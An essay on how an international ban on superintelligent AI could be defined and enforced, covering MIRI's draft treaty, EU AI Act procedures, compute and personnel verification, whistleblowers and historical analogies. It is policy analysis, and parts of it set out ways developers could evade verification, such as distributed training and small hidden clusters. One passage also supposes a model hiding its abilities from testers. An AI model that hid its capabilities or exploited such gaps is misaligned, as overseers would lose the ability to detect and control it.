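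Other tests would ban a system for what it could do. A system would fail if it worked well when other researchers copied it into a different field, or if a red team (people who attack a system to find its dangers) could make it perform certain forbidden tasks. He also suggested forbidding searches through very rich spaces of possible algorithms, and anything that made such searches much faster.

These tests might have given different results for the transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017 as a better way to translate between languages. Translation is a specific task, and the researchers had reasons for their design that came from it, so the transformer might well have passed the tests of declared purpose. It would have failed the copying test, because the same paper showed that it could also analyse the grammar of English sentences. Researchers later used it for images,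 proteins and many other kinds of data.

But the copying test would also catch harmless work. In 2017 Google DeepMind extended AlphaGo Zero's method to chess and shogi, a Japanese board game, and the resulting program played both better than the best existing programs. Many basic statistical tools also work in every field. The result of the test also depends on whether the inspectors copy a whole system or only some of its components. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, is useless for writing essays, but some of its components are closely related to those in a language model.

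To apply the test, inspectors have to try the method in other fields. If it works, they have done the experiment the ban was meant to prevent and know the result. They would therefore need to keep the experiment small and secret, but a small experiment could miss a method whose advantage appears only in large runs.

Testing for forbidden tasks has the weaknesses of any capability test. The limit on searches is his most interesting idea for dealing with unknown methods because it applies to the process of finding them. It would need a much tighter definition, though, because ordinary training is a search through possible settings of a network's parameters.

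### A committee under pressure

Benson-Tilsen worried more about the committee than about any single test. He thought that if the committee went wrong, its members could easily pretend to have drawn a good boundary. He expected this to happen because so many people would want fewer restrictions. He asked for examples of officials who had managed an unclear policy well under strong pressure.

One of MIRI's drafters replied that they had no good answers about the details of Article VIII and would probably spend a couple of months on them. The later work has focused on verification instead. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) catalogues 28 ways to check whether people are obeying research restrictions, but treats the choice of which research to restrict as outside its scope. It does give an example of a precise rule for preventing AI that can do AI research. An agreement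 might limit code to 5% of the training data and require the finished model to score below a set level on tests of research ability. That rule would be much easier to apply than "materially advance", but it covers only one route to ASI.

Hernández had heard of the kind of pressure Benson-Tilsen feared. People who worked on the European code of practice for general-purpose AI told her that successive versions became weaker after comments from the companies expected to sign it. The experts felt they had to concede or risk delay or getting no signatures. Her account is second-hand. The code was also voluntary, so companies could threaten not to sign. They could not opt out of a binding law, but they would have more reason to lobby.

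MIRI's draft gives its Director-General some protection. The Executive Council appoints the Director-General for four years and can recall them, but its decisions require consensus, so neither the United States nor China could dismiss a Director-General alone. The term can be renewed once, but both countries would have to agree, so a Director-General who wanted a second term would have a reason not to offend either.

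Thalidomide is one good answer to Benson-Tilsen's request for examples. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell the drug, a sedative already popular in Europe. Under the law at the time, the application would succeed automatically after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. Frances Kelsey, the official reviewing it, thought the safety evidence was poor. She kept returning the application as incomplete, which restarted the 60 days, while the company complained to her and her superiors for more than a year. In late 1961 doctors linked the drug to severe birth defects.

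Kelsey resisted the pressure, but she had to work around a rule that favoured the company whenever officials did nothing. Congress reversed the rule in 1962, so a new drug now needs approval before anyone can sell it.

### Forbidding whatever nobody has approved

MIRI's draft applies a similar rule to training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Before starting one, a developer must give the technical body all the code and data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and either can demand changes. They check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, the AI Technique Whitelist. The technical body also approves a set of small changes in advance, so that a developer does not have to stop whenever an engineer adjusts a setting. The draft sets no deadline for the inspectors' answer.

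Inspectors using the list have to decide whether a method is new, which is easier than deciding whether it leads to ASI. Scher would have them check that each algorithm is "either previously known or irrelevant to frontier AI", perhaps with software that checks the code without revealing it. Someone still has to judge when a variation becomes a new method. Patent examiners routinely make comparable decisions, though an American applicant typically waits about two years for a decision.

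The list covers network designs, training procedures and ways of producing data, but leaves out methods that do not change a model's parameters, such as better instructions to a finished model. Under Article VIII, the division could restrict research on using inference more effectively, but only by relying on the general wording.

Scher's paper extends the idea of approval to research plans. Researchers doing controlled work would register each project with the authorities before starting it. He thinks this would mainly prevent accidental violations. It would also leave offenders with fewer excuses, because a forbidden project could go ahead only if the authorities had misclassified it or the researchers had avoided registration. He admits that predicting where research will lead is inherently difficult.

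The commenter who wanted to permit only a "Verifiably Incapable System" would have gone much further than MIRI by treating all other AI as AGI. A system could qualify if its developer trained it only on safe, narrow data, such as protein structures. A model that reasons in written steps could qualify if its reinforcement learning stayed below a compute limit, which the commenter left blank. Anything else would need approval from a single governing body, which would also consider researchers' opinions.

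For a new design, the commenter suggested starting with small, primitive models and measuring how their abilities grew with scale. Researchers would then estimate the size at which a model could become dangerous or could hide its abilities from testers. If the planned model was very unlikely to reach that point, they could train it and test it as widely as possible. This is more specific than anything in Article VIII, but it assumes that researchers can reliably predict the dangers of large models from small ones. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, so a forecast based on small versions could easily have been too low.

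One objection is that such a rule would catch harmless things, as a similar definition of nuclear weapons would catch tap water. This objection is strong against a proposal that covers all AI. Another participant replied that simple exemptions would solve most of the problem. For instance, nuclear weapons are made of metal, so the law could exempt anything made of paper, such as printed books.

The objection is weaker against MIRI's list, which does not apply to small training runs or ordinary software. The list is also rather like the exemption for anything built to a 1925 design, because it would start with methods people have already used. But a familiar training method can produce something new when a developer uses far more compute, so the list is safe only with a compute limit.

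An approved-methods list would also delay useful work. Critics of American drug regulation have long argued that patients suffer while they wait for drugs to be approved, and someone with a better way to train medical models could make the same complaint. MIRI would let the technical body grant exceptions for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety research, even for training runs above the general ban's threshold. Developers would then have good reason to describe their projects as medical.

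### One new method under three procedures

Suppose a university group finds a way to reach any capability with a tenth of the usual training compute. The group has tested the method in runs of 10²¹ FLOP, which nobody would monitor under MIRI's draft.

The group now wants to build a model that used to take 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well above the threshold for MIRI's ban. With the new method it takes 5 × 10²³, which is below the threshold but still needs approval, and the method is not on the list. The inspectors refuse approval, and the project stops before training begins. This requires no amendment, and one country's inspector can block the project.

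Smaller runs are harder to stop. With the new method, a legal, unmonitored run of 10²² FLOP would match a run of 10²³ FLOP that used older methods. Once the Director-General learned of the method, an emergency order could prohibit further research on it and lower both compute thresholds tenfold the same day. Monitoring would then begin at 10²¹ FLOP, which a single H100 can reach in about a month, so many more people would have to report their work.

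After 30 days the order would lapse unless both the United States and China approved it. This veto makes new prohibitions hard to keep in force, though it also makes unapproved methods easy to refuse. If the group worked in China and Beijing valued the method, China could end the order by withholding its vote. The general wording of Article VIII would still apply, but the Executive Council decides whether a country has broken the agreement, and China would have a veto there too.

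In Europe, a company could use the method to cut the compute needed to train a model from 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to 5 × 10²⁴, half the level at which the AI Act presumes high-impact capabilities. The European Commission could still designate the model as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It would consider the model's size, data, test results, autonomy and number of users as well as its compute. The Act sets no timetable for designation, and gathering the evidence could take weeks or months. If the model were designated, the company could ask for a reassessment after six months.

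The Commission can also lower the threshold itself, and the Act mentions "algorithmic improvements" as a reason to do so. After consulting national experts, it adopts the change and sends it to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents member governments. They have three months to object and can extend this by another three. The change can take effect sooner only if both say that they won't object. Including drafting, the process would probably take longer than six months.

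Both routes lead to safety duties, not a ban. The Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model from the market where necessary, but it must propose legislation to add a prohibited practice to Article 5, which commonly takes a year or more.

Finally, imagine an American law that bans training above 10²⁵ FLOP, has no general clause, and gives no agency the power to change the threshold. The same run of 5 × 10²⁴ would be legal until both chambers of Congress passed an amendment and the president signed it. Congress sometimes acts quickly. In 2008, when the financial system was visibly failing, it approved a $700 billion bank rescue two weeks after the Treasury proposed it. But it took 14 years after the Supreme Court's ruling to add aircraft to the stolen-vehicle law. And because the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws, Congress could not punish anyone for training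 a model before the amendment, although it could forbid them to keep using it.

| Procedure | Time before it affects the new method | What could block or end it |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's approved-methods list | None, for runs that need approval | Both countries agree to add the method |
| MIRI's emergency order | Same day | Lapses after 30 days without approval from both countries |
| EU designation of one model | No fixed period, probably weeks or months | Reassessment or a court ruling |
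| EU change to the threshold | Probably six months or more | Objection by Parliament or the Council |
| Act of Congress | Two weeks in an emergency, often years | Either chamber, or a presidential veto |

All these periods begin only when officials learn of the method. According to the September 2025 commenter, reasoning took about four months to spread from OpenAI to university researchers. If the new method spread as fast, other groups would probably start using it before the European threshold was changed. The Commission could designate a single model more quickly, but it would have to repeat the process for each new one.

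The yearly adjustment in the Sanders–Casar bill avoids the worst of these delays, but if a method is discovered just after an adjustment, the next could be almost a year away. American drug law has a faster procedure. The Attorney General can add a drug to the strictest category after 30 days' notice, and the order lasts two years, with a possible one-year extension. The Supreme Court upheld this power in 1991, even though using it creates a new crime without a vote in Congress. An AI law could copy this procedure and drop the notice period for urgent cases. MIRI's emergency order would be stronger if it lasted as long as the drug orders, or if it stayed in force until the Executive Council voted to end it.

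## Detecting work on an unlisted method

The university group in the last example tested its method in runs of 10²¹ FLOP, which nobody monitors under MIRI's draft. If the group kept quiet, the Director-General would have no reason to issue an emergency order. A general prohibition would make the group's work illegal, but inspectors look for things they already know about, such as large clusters of chips, and a new method may not need any of them.

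### What chips give away

An H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling. Sixteen use about as much electricity as three cars charging at home, while 100,000 need about 140 megawatts and a very large building. Scher and colleagues judge how easily governments could find clusters of different sizes. The table compares their judgments with the time each cluster would need to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which MIRI's ban starts, if the chips ran at 40% utilisation.

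| H100s in the cluster | Could governments find it? | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Yes, it is hard to hide | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | Probably | 3 days |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 1 month |
| 100 | Perhaps only with difficulty | 10 months |
| 16 | Harder still | 5 years |

With today's algorithms, a cluster that intelligence agencies might miss could break the compute ban in a month. With a method ten times as efficient, 100 chips could do as much in that month as 1,000 do now.

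Once inspectors know where a cluster is, they also have to find out what it is being used for. Under the draft, owners could keep using their chips to run existing models but not to train large new ones. The two activities look different from outside because chips constantly exchange corrections to the model's parameters during training, but send each other much less when running a finished model. Inspectors could fit slow cables between the chips, which would make training inefficient while still allowing the chips to run models. MIRI published a project on such limits in July 2026.

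MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a more thorough check. The owner commits to a record of everything the chips did, and inspectors rerun a random selection of those computations on machines they trust. If the results differ, the record is false. The check could show whether the chips were training and which models they ran.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that countries could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, which would include installing special hardware and building a data centre that both sides trust. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, also think countries could eventually do it, but expect that cheats could get round the technical checks until engineers have done much more work on them. They consider only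 projects that use thousands of chips for months, which excludes a small run with a better algorithm.

Some of these signs also depend on the training method. Scher and colleagues say that training needs more communication than inference "using the algorithms of 2025". DiLoCo, the technique for training in several places at once, already needs far less communication. Reinforcement learning also makes training harder to tell apart from inference, because the model spends much of its training writing out answers, as it does in ordinary use. An inspector who relied on network traffic could miss a new training method that produced little traffic.

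MIRI has already found one gap of this kind in its own draft. The draft required owners to register any cluster above a certain computing power, but someone could have spread a training run over many sites too small to register. The draft's wording prohibited this, since it counted chips "networked to perform workloads together" as one cluster. But MIRI notes in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) that "forbidden things aren't necessarily enforceable". Inspectors had little chance of detecting the scheme from the general wording alone, because the owner of any site they found could deny that it belonged to a network. To give inspectors a number to check, MIRI added a limit on the chips' memory, which it estimates would nearly double the cost of evasion and require five times as many sites.

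### How little computing an idea needs

Researchers usually have to test a new algorithm, which requires chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training improvements that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used, and estimates the compute behind the experiments in each original paper. About half needed no more than the capacity of eight H100s. The researchers who introduced the transformer trained all their models on one machine with eight older chips, using about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total. Nine of the 36 used almost no training compute because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, which could be checked without training a whole model.

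Scher calls a cluster of eight H100s "effectively undetectable". He knows of no way to reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so researchers used more compute than he counted. Excluding ideas that used almost no compute, he found that the amount used to develop new ideas was growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the typical idea of 2028 would take 10²⁴ FLOP to develop, and inspectors might notice it. But the trend comes from years when leading laboratories had plenty of chips. Barnett expects researchers under a strict limit to run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner.

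A limit on chips is more useful at the next stage. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret group would want to try its method at scale. If it had only a small cluster, it would be tempted to rent time on a large monitored one. Inspectors checking its code there against the list of approved techniques could catch the new method without knowing what the group had invented. If software did the checking, it would have to be hard to fool.

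This review of code does not cover a group with a large secret cluster. Under MIRI's draft, it also starts only at 10²² FLOP, so a group could test a new algorithm below that level even on monitored chips. Governments could close this second gap by extending the review to all training on monitored chips, but they would then have to inspect a lot of harmless work.

Inspectors could also test finished models. If a model performs much better than known methods could achieve with its declared compute, its developer may have used a new method. This is one of the few checks that could reveal a method inspectors have never imagined, but it requires access to the model and a good forecast of how well it should perform. Researchers don't have such forecasts. Developers already differ so widely in efficiency that a secret improvement would have to be very large to stand out.

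### Watching the people

If inspectors cannot find the chips, they might still track the researchers. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because few people can advance the most capable systems. They added up the contributors named in the announcements or technical reports for six models and got 2,708, including 470 for GPT-5, 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5 and 199 for DeepSeek-V3. Companies such as Anthropic and xAI do not publish comparable lists, so Scher and colleagues raised the figure to about 5,000 for all the top companies.

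Estimates of how many people have the relevant expertise vary widely. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, the largest chip companies employ around a million, and perhaps tens of millions have some basic technical knowledge of AI. At the other extreme, David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge computing budget to build a leading model. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall figure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives "hundreds to thousands", even counting experts in chip design and manufacture.

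These are rough counts of the people who build today's models. Someone working on a different kind of AI, such as one based on the wiring of brains, might not appear in any of the six lists. The estimate is therefore more useful for policing improvements to current methods than for detecting the unfamiliar approaches that a general clause is supposed to cover.

Inspectors could interview the people they had identified about their current work. Scher suggests lie detectors as an extra check, though he notes that scientists have not shown them to be reliable for screening. Governments could place auditors inside former AI companies, much as the American nuclear regulator has kept resident inspectors at power plants since 1978.

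*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes that intelligence agencies look for covert projects by watching for researchers who suddenly change their habits. Georgi Flerov noticed such a change before he wrote to Stalin about uranium in 1942. American physicists had stopped publishing work on fission, and he guessed that it had become secret. An AI research ban would make a halt in publishing a much weaker clue, because law-abiding researchers would stop publishing too.

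Whistleblowers may be the best source on a method that nobody outside the project has heard of. MIRI's draft would protect them from retaliation, offer asylum to them and their families, and cancel any contract that stopped them reporting a violation. Such contracts are a real obstacle. In 2024 OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign broad promises of silence or lose their vested shares (Bullock and Arnold, *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, 2025). The company apologised and said it would not enforce the promises. Scher would also consider paying informants. The American financial regulator gives them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

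If the law bans only listed methods, however long the list, an employee who sees colleagues using an unlisted one has no violation to report. A general prohibition lets her report that the project seems to be heading towards ASI and leave others to decide whether she is right. Reporting is less likely to expose a small team, though, because a team of three has far fewer potential informants than a company of 3,000.

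If a tip looked credible, the draft would allow a challenge inspection, with access to the site within 24 hours. The Executive Council would have to approve the inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could veto one on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it, although no country has ever asked for a challenge inspection. A council of two would need a simpler rule, such as letting either member order an inspection.

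### When AI systems do the research

Counting researchers is less useful for detecting a project if AI systems do the work. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to prepare to slow automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, an American think tank, reads their letter as a claim that the companies are close to fully automating AI research. If they are, a secret project might need only a capable model, some chips and one or two people.

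Scher accepts most of this. He expects AI systems to be doing a large part of the research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. People can copy a model in minutes, and a small one can run on a home computer. But governments can watch AI systems much more closely than they could ethically watch people. Companies already screen what users ask their models to catch attempts to make weapons, and they could screen for AI research as well. Screening works only on monitored chips, though, and running a model takes relatively few chips. The estimate of the number of researchers is a reason to start restrictions early, while human experts are still a bottleneck, but an agreement meant to last for decades would be unwise to rely on it.

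### Would governments cheat?

In November 2025 MIRI answered the objection that countries would sign the agreement and then build ASI in secret. It addressed detection and deterrence separately.

One author expected governments to find the vast majority of existing chips and nearly all new ones, and guessed that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape detection. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, about twice the size of the largest with a public estimate, would take eight years on 10,000 chips or two months on 500,000, if the chips worked together at 40% utilisation. The hidden chips would probably have many different owners, and they would wear out, but a government could be hiding a large share of them.

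The author admitted that limits on chips would have prevented only about a third of the improvements Barnett studied, and hoped that watching people would help prevent the rest. The author guessed that progress in algorithms might fall to a third of its present rate if the 500 best researchers stopped work.

The reply depends more on deterrence. The author argued that leaders who believed ASI would kill everyone would spend billions on better inspections and threaten to destroy any AI facility they were not allowed to check. The author concluded that the main obstacle was a lack of political will rather than physical impossibility, "at least for now".

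This answer is reasonable for a state with large data centres, which other states can find and threaten. It is weaker for a small project, because other states can't bomb a laboratory they don't know about. One reader asked what would stop a Latin American drug cartel from building ASI, since it has money, hidden premises and no treaty obligations. A member of the team replied that governments would deny it chips, that few people had the necessary skills, and that most of those people would not work for a cartel. The first two points hold only while ASI needs many chips and rare expertise.

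### The Soviet biological weapons programme

Without inspections, a government can join a general ban and still break it, as the Soviet Union did. It helped negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans biological weapons however anyone makes them, and was one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official documents. Around the time it signed, it began a major expansion of its biological weapons programme.

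Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation founded in the early 1970s that appeared to make vaccines and other civilian products. Ken Alibek, who became its deputy head, later said that the whole programme employed about 60,000 people at its peak in the late 1980s. A factory at Stepnogorsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, could have made about 300 tonnes of anthrax in less than a year of wartime production. Soviet scientists also used genetic engineering, then a new technology, to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics. The treaty covered all of this work from the start, but its coverage did not help other governments detect the work.

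In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The American government voiced its suspicions the following year. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. The KGB took the hospital records, but two local pathologists hid tissue samples. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Matthew Meselson of Harvard and his colleagues mapped where the victims had been on the day of the leak and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

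Western governments learned how big the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989, 14 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect. Britain and the United States pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private, and their experts visited four sites in January 1991, where their hosts denied everything. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the 1979 anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk, and ordered an end to offensive work. Russia never opened its main military biological laboratories to foreign inspectors, and the American government still accuses it of having an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

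The treaty made the Soviet biological weapons programme illegal, so the Soviet Union had to hide it and could not openly use it as a deterrent, as it did with its nuclear missiles. When Pasechnik defected, Britain and the United States could demand that Moscow keep a promise it had already made. Nearly 190 countries now belong to the treaty, and none openly claims a right to biological weapons. The treaty is not the only reason, since the United States had renounced these weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed.

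Inspections might also have weakened the Soviet motive for cheating. Alibek said he had believed the Americans were secretly doing the same thing, until he toured their abandoned facilities in December 1991. He left for the United States the next year.

The comparison is discouraging for a ban on ASI. The Soviet programme had tens of thousands of employees, yet 14 years passed before a senior insider exposed it. A project based on an algorithm that needs little compute could be a thousand times smaller. The Soviet Union was unusually closed, and the treaty had none of the inspections, rewards or asylum that MIRI proposes, so a better-designed agreement might do better. It would also need to, because the world might not survive an ASI as it survived the Soviet violation.

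### Expensive ASI, cheap ASI and the cases between

In the first of the September 2025 commenter's two cases, ASI needs far larger training runs than those of 2025, and limits on data centres can work. Ten times the largest run with a public estimate is about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which would take 100,000 H100s four years. A developer who wanted to finish sooner would need a larger site, which governments could find. In this case, a general prohibition adds little beyond covering runs disguised or divided to evade the numerical limits and giving governments grounds to act while they correct those limits.

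The commenter saw no rule that would help if dangerous AI can be built with an algorithm that needs little compute. That may be too pessimistic, because laws deter people as well as catching them. Most researchers want a salary, colleagues and a clean record. Scher informally estimates that a ban with serious penalties would cut frontier AI research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If the rate of discovery were proportional to effort, an algorithm that open research would find in two years would then take at least 20. Only a general prohibition could have this effect on unlisted methods. But Scher calls his figure speculative, AI systems could replace the missing researchers, and one lucky group could still succeed much sooner.

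Between these extremes, a few people might discover a method on a small cluster but need thousands of chips to turn it into ASI. The transformer developed roughly this way. Researchers tested it on eight chips, and Gundlach and colleagues found that its advantage grew with scale. A general clause could make the most difference here, because the discovery would already be illegal when the group looked for more chips. A supplier could refuse to rent the chips, an employee could report the plan, and an inspector who found unfamiliar code could stop the run without waiting for anyone to amend the list.

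A method that needed only a few hundred chips would be much harder to stop. The group could buy them gradually and might never have to deal with an inspector. The authorities would probably depend on an informant, and they would have perhaps a few months to find one, from the first purchase to the end of training.

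## Agreeing on what makes the process dangerous

An employee reports a secret project only if she thinks it is dangerous enough to be worth the trouble. The commenter in the September 2025 exchange wanted everyone from researchers to governments to make the same judgment. A researcher who understands why ASI could kill everyone has a reason to drop a promising method even if no law mentions it. If she carries on, her colleagues have a reason to report her. A government that shares their view will shut the project down before working out which clause it broke.

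Like a general clause, this understanding would cover methods that nobody has listed. It would also influence people when no inspector is watching. But one leader who understands the danger may still decide to build ASI, as simple arithmetic shows.

Suppose she thinks ASI would destroy everyone with probability p. She values getting it first and keeping control of it at +1, a rival doing so at −1, and destruction at −100. If nobody else is building it, going ahead is worth

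(1 − p) − 100p

to her, compared with 0 for leaving it alone. She should leave it alone if p is above about 1%.

Now suppose she is certain that a rival will build it if she doesn't. She faces the same risk of destruction either way, so going ahead is still worth (1 − p) − 100p, while holding back is worth −(1 − p) − 100p. Going ahead is better at every p below 100%. The figures are invented, and a race would probably raise p by making both sides careless. Still, fear of destruction may not stop her unless she trusts the rival to hold back or is almost certain that ASI would destroy whoever built it. The commenter had that near-certainty in mind, and called using an ASI that nobody understands "Unilaterally Assured Destruction".

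### What restrained the nuclear powers

The commenter thought the world had avoided nuclear war because enough leaders could picture what it would do to them. The commenter also credited the lucky fact that some steps in making a bomb need a state's resources and are hard to hide, but conceded that a few small states had got the bomb anyway.

Leaders did act on this fear. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a direct line between their capitals and, with Britain, banned all nuclear tests except those underground. In 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Yet the world's stockpile roughly doubled after the crisis, peaking at about 70,000 warheads in 1986. Fear did far more to stop leaders from using the weapons than from building them. Restraint in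 use would not be enough for ASI, because a system that nobody controls might do its damage without anyone deciding to use it.

The commenter's better argument was about enforcement: governments usually stop nuclear projects with sanctions or air strikes, regardless of legal arguments. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor near Baghdad. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, international inspectors had reported no violation, and the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. Iraq then secretly expanded its weapons work, including the electromagnetic separators that inspectors found ten years later. Some historians think the raid encouraged this expansion. A government willing to act on its own judgment doesn't have to wait for a list, but its attacks give countries that might be targeted next a reason to hide their work.

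The commenter also told a second-hand story about persuasion, in which a physics student described an idea of his own to some nuclear security specialists. They went quiet, then asked him never to mention it again. As far as the story goes, he had broken no rule, and the specialists were relying on him to see why they asked. The story illustrates how shared understanding could suppress an idea that no list contains.

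### What company lawyers would do

Hernández agreed that support from government leaders matters, but she expected a ban that relied on it to fail, because company lawyers would look for loopholes in whatever text the leaders signed. She also doubted that the leaders would stand firm, because by her account industry comments had weakened the voluntary European code of practice.

The published drafts are consistent with part of her account. The first, from November 2024, listed six kinds of systemic risk, including large-scale discrimination and the use of models to automate AI research. The March 2025 draft moved discrimination to a list of risks that companies could choose to consider, and members of the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act objected. The final code of July 2025 names four risks that companies must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks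 and harmful manipulation. Automated AI research is no longer listed separately among the main risks.

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, complained in April 2025 that the largest developers had their own workshops with the experts drafting the code, while most other participants had far less access. But the drafts do not explain why the experts made each change, and they do not confirm what the experts told Hernández privately. The companies also did not get everything they wanted. Meta refused to sign the final code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

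Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* gives a more recent example. Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for California's SB 53 while keeping its own safety policy alongside it. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, concludes that the company will write one document for the law and another "for real" if it has to. A company could have innocent reasons for keeping two documents, since a legal filing has to follow the statute, but regulators who read only the filing could learn less than they think about how the company makes decisions.

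The commenter did not dispute Hernández's description of corporate influence. The commenter replied that if companies still had that much power over governments as superintelligence approached, "there's an excellent chance we all die", and that we would probably be dead already if governments had enforced nuclear non-proliferation the way Europe enforces its data protection rules. But the commenter expected compliance lawyers to play a key part in any ban, and objected only to relying on them alone.

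The disagreement is therefore smaller than the exchange suggests. A company can exploit a gap in the text only if officials let it, so drafting mistakes do less harm when officials are convinced of the danger. But leaders change their minds or lose elections, and a written clause remains in force under successors who may not share their fear.

### Biologists who stopped

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a kind of bacteria that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, phoned Berg to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped. Berg postponed the experiment, though no rule forbade it.

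In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. These included giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. As far as anyone knows, everybody complied. The following February about 150 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to the estimated risk, such as using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. The American government's health research agency turned their conclusions into detailed guidelines in 1976.

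Asilomar is good evidence that researchers can recognise a danger in a new method and restrain themselves before any law requires it. But the researchers there gave up very little. The pause lasted about seven months and ended with permission to go ahead. The field was small, most of its members depended on a few public funders, and nobody was selling anything yet.

Commercial pressure soon followed. By 1977 several groups were racing to clone the gene for insulin, and one at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the authorities had not yet certified as safe. The group destroyed the material and repeated the work. Meanwhile, the Soviet biological weapons programme was secretly adopting genetic engineering.

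### The scientist who went ahead

Heritable gene editing changes an embryo, egg or sperm so that the resulting person can pass the change on to children. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that using it in patients would be irresponsible until researchers had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Most scientists in the field accepted this.

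In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. He knew about the norm against such editing and maintained that his work was ethical. Several American scientists had known something of his plans, and some had advised him not to go ahead, but none made the plans public. Some later said they had not known whom to tell. An AI agreement could solve that problem by naming an office to receive such reports, as MIRI's draft would.

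Enforcement went more as the commenter would have hoped. Chinese guidelines from 2003 forbade what He had done but carried no criminal penalty. Officials were sure that he had done something terrible, so prosecutors charged him with practising medicine illegally, and in December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison. China made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime in 2021. By then the twins and a third child had been born. With ASI, one person who disagreed with everyone else might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

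The norm against embryo editing was also partly an agreement that the method was unsafe for now, so people have a reason to reconsider as the method improves. In 2025 an American start-up called Preventive raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe. Agreement that ASI is too dangerous to build with today's methods could weaken in the same way if someone invented a method that looked safer.

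### Opposing an aim before anyone has a method

The closest scientific parallel to a general ban on ASI concerns mirror life. Proteins and DNA can each exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and all known life uses the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 researchers warned in *Science* that such a bacterium might spread unchecked, because immune systems would struggle to recognise it and the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it. They thought making one was at least ten years away.

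"Confronting risks of mirror life" recommended that nobody do research with the goal of creating mirror bacteria, and that funders refuse to pay for it, unless strong new evidence showed it to be safe. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who co-wrote the paper, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up. Because the recommendation specifies a result, it also applies to methods that nobody has invented yet.

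The mirror bacteria case shows that scientists can agree on a general prohibition without knowing how anyone would break it. Agreement was easier because they can define a mirror bacterium precisely and few people expected to make money from one. Biologists have found it harder to agree on precursors. Mirror-image proteins could make long-lasting medicines, so the scientists who warned against mirror bacteria wanted that work to continue. Others have since argued about whether researchers should stop before making a mirror ribosome, the structure that would let a cell produce such proteins in quantity. Precursors to ASI pose the same problem, but much more money depends on them, and ASI has no comparably precise definition.

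### What AI developers have agreed

AI developers have long agreed that the danger exists. In 2023 Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who run OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. All three companies kept building more capable systems. In March 2025 Alexandr Wang co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which warns about the danger. A few months later he went to Meta to lead a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

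*Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 letter from employees of AI companies, also named a process, the automation of AI research. The signatories write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating it, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. The letter had 1,134 signatories when it appeared, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who signed it, prints the full text in *Import AI 467*.

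They ask for the tools to pace this research but do not ask anyone to slow down yet, let alone call for a prohibition like the one in the Statement on Superintelligence. They say this is because every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The leader in the arithmetic above who expects her rival to go ahead is in the same position.

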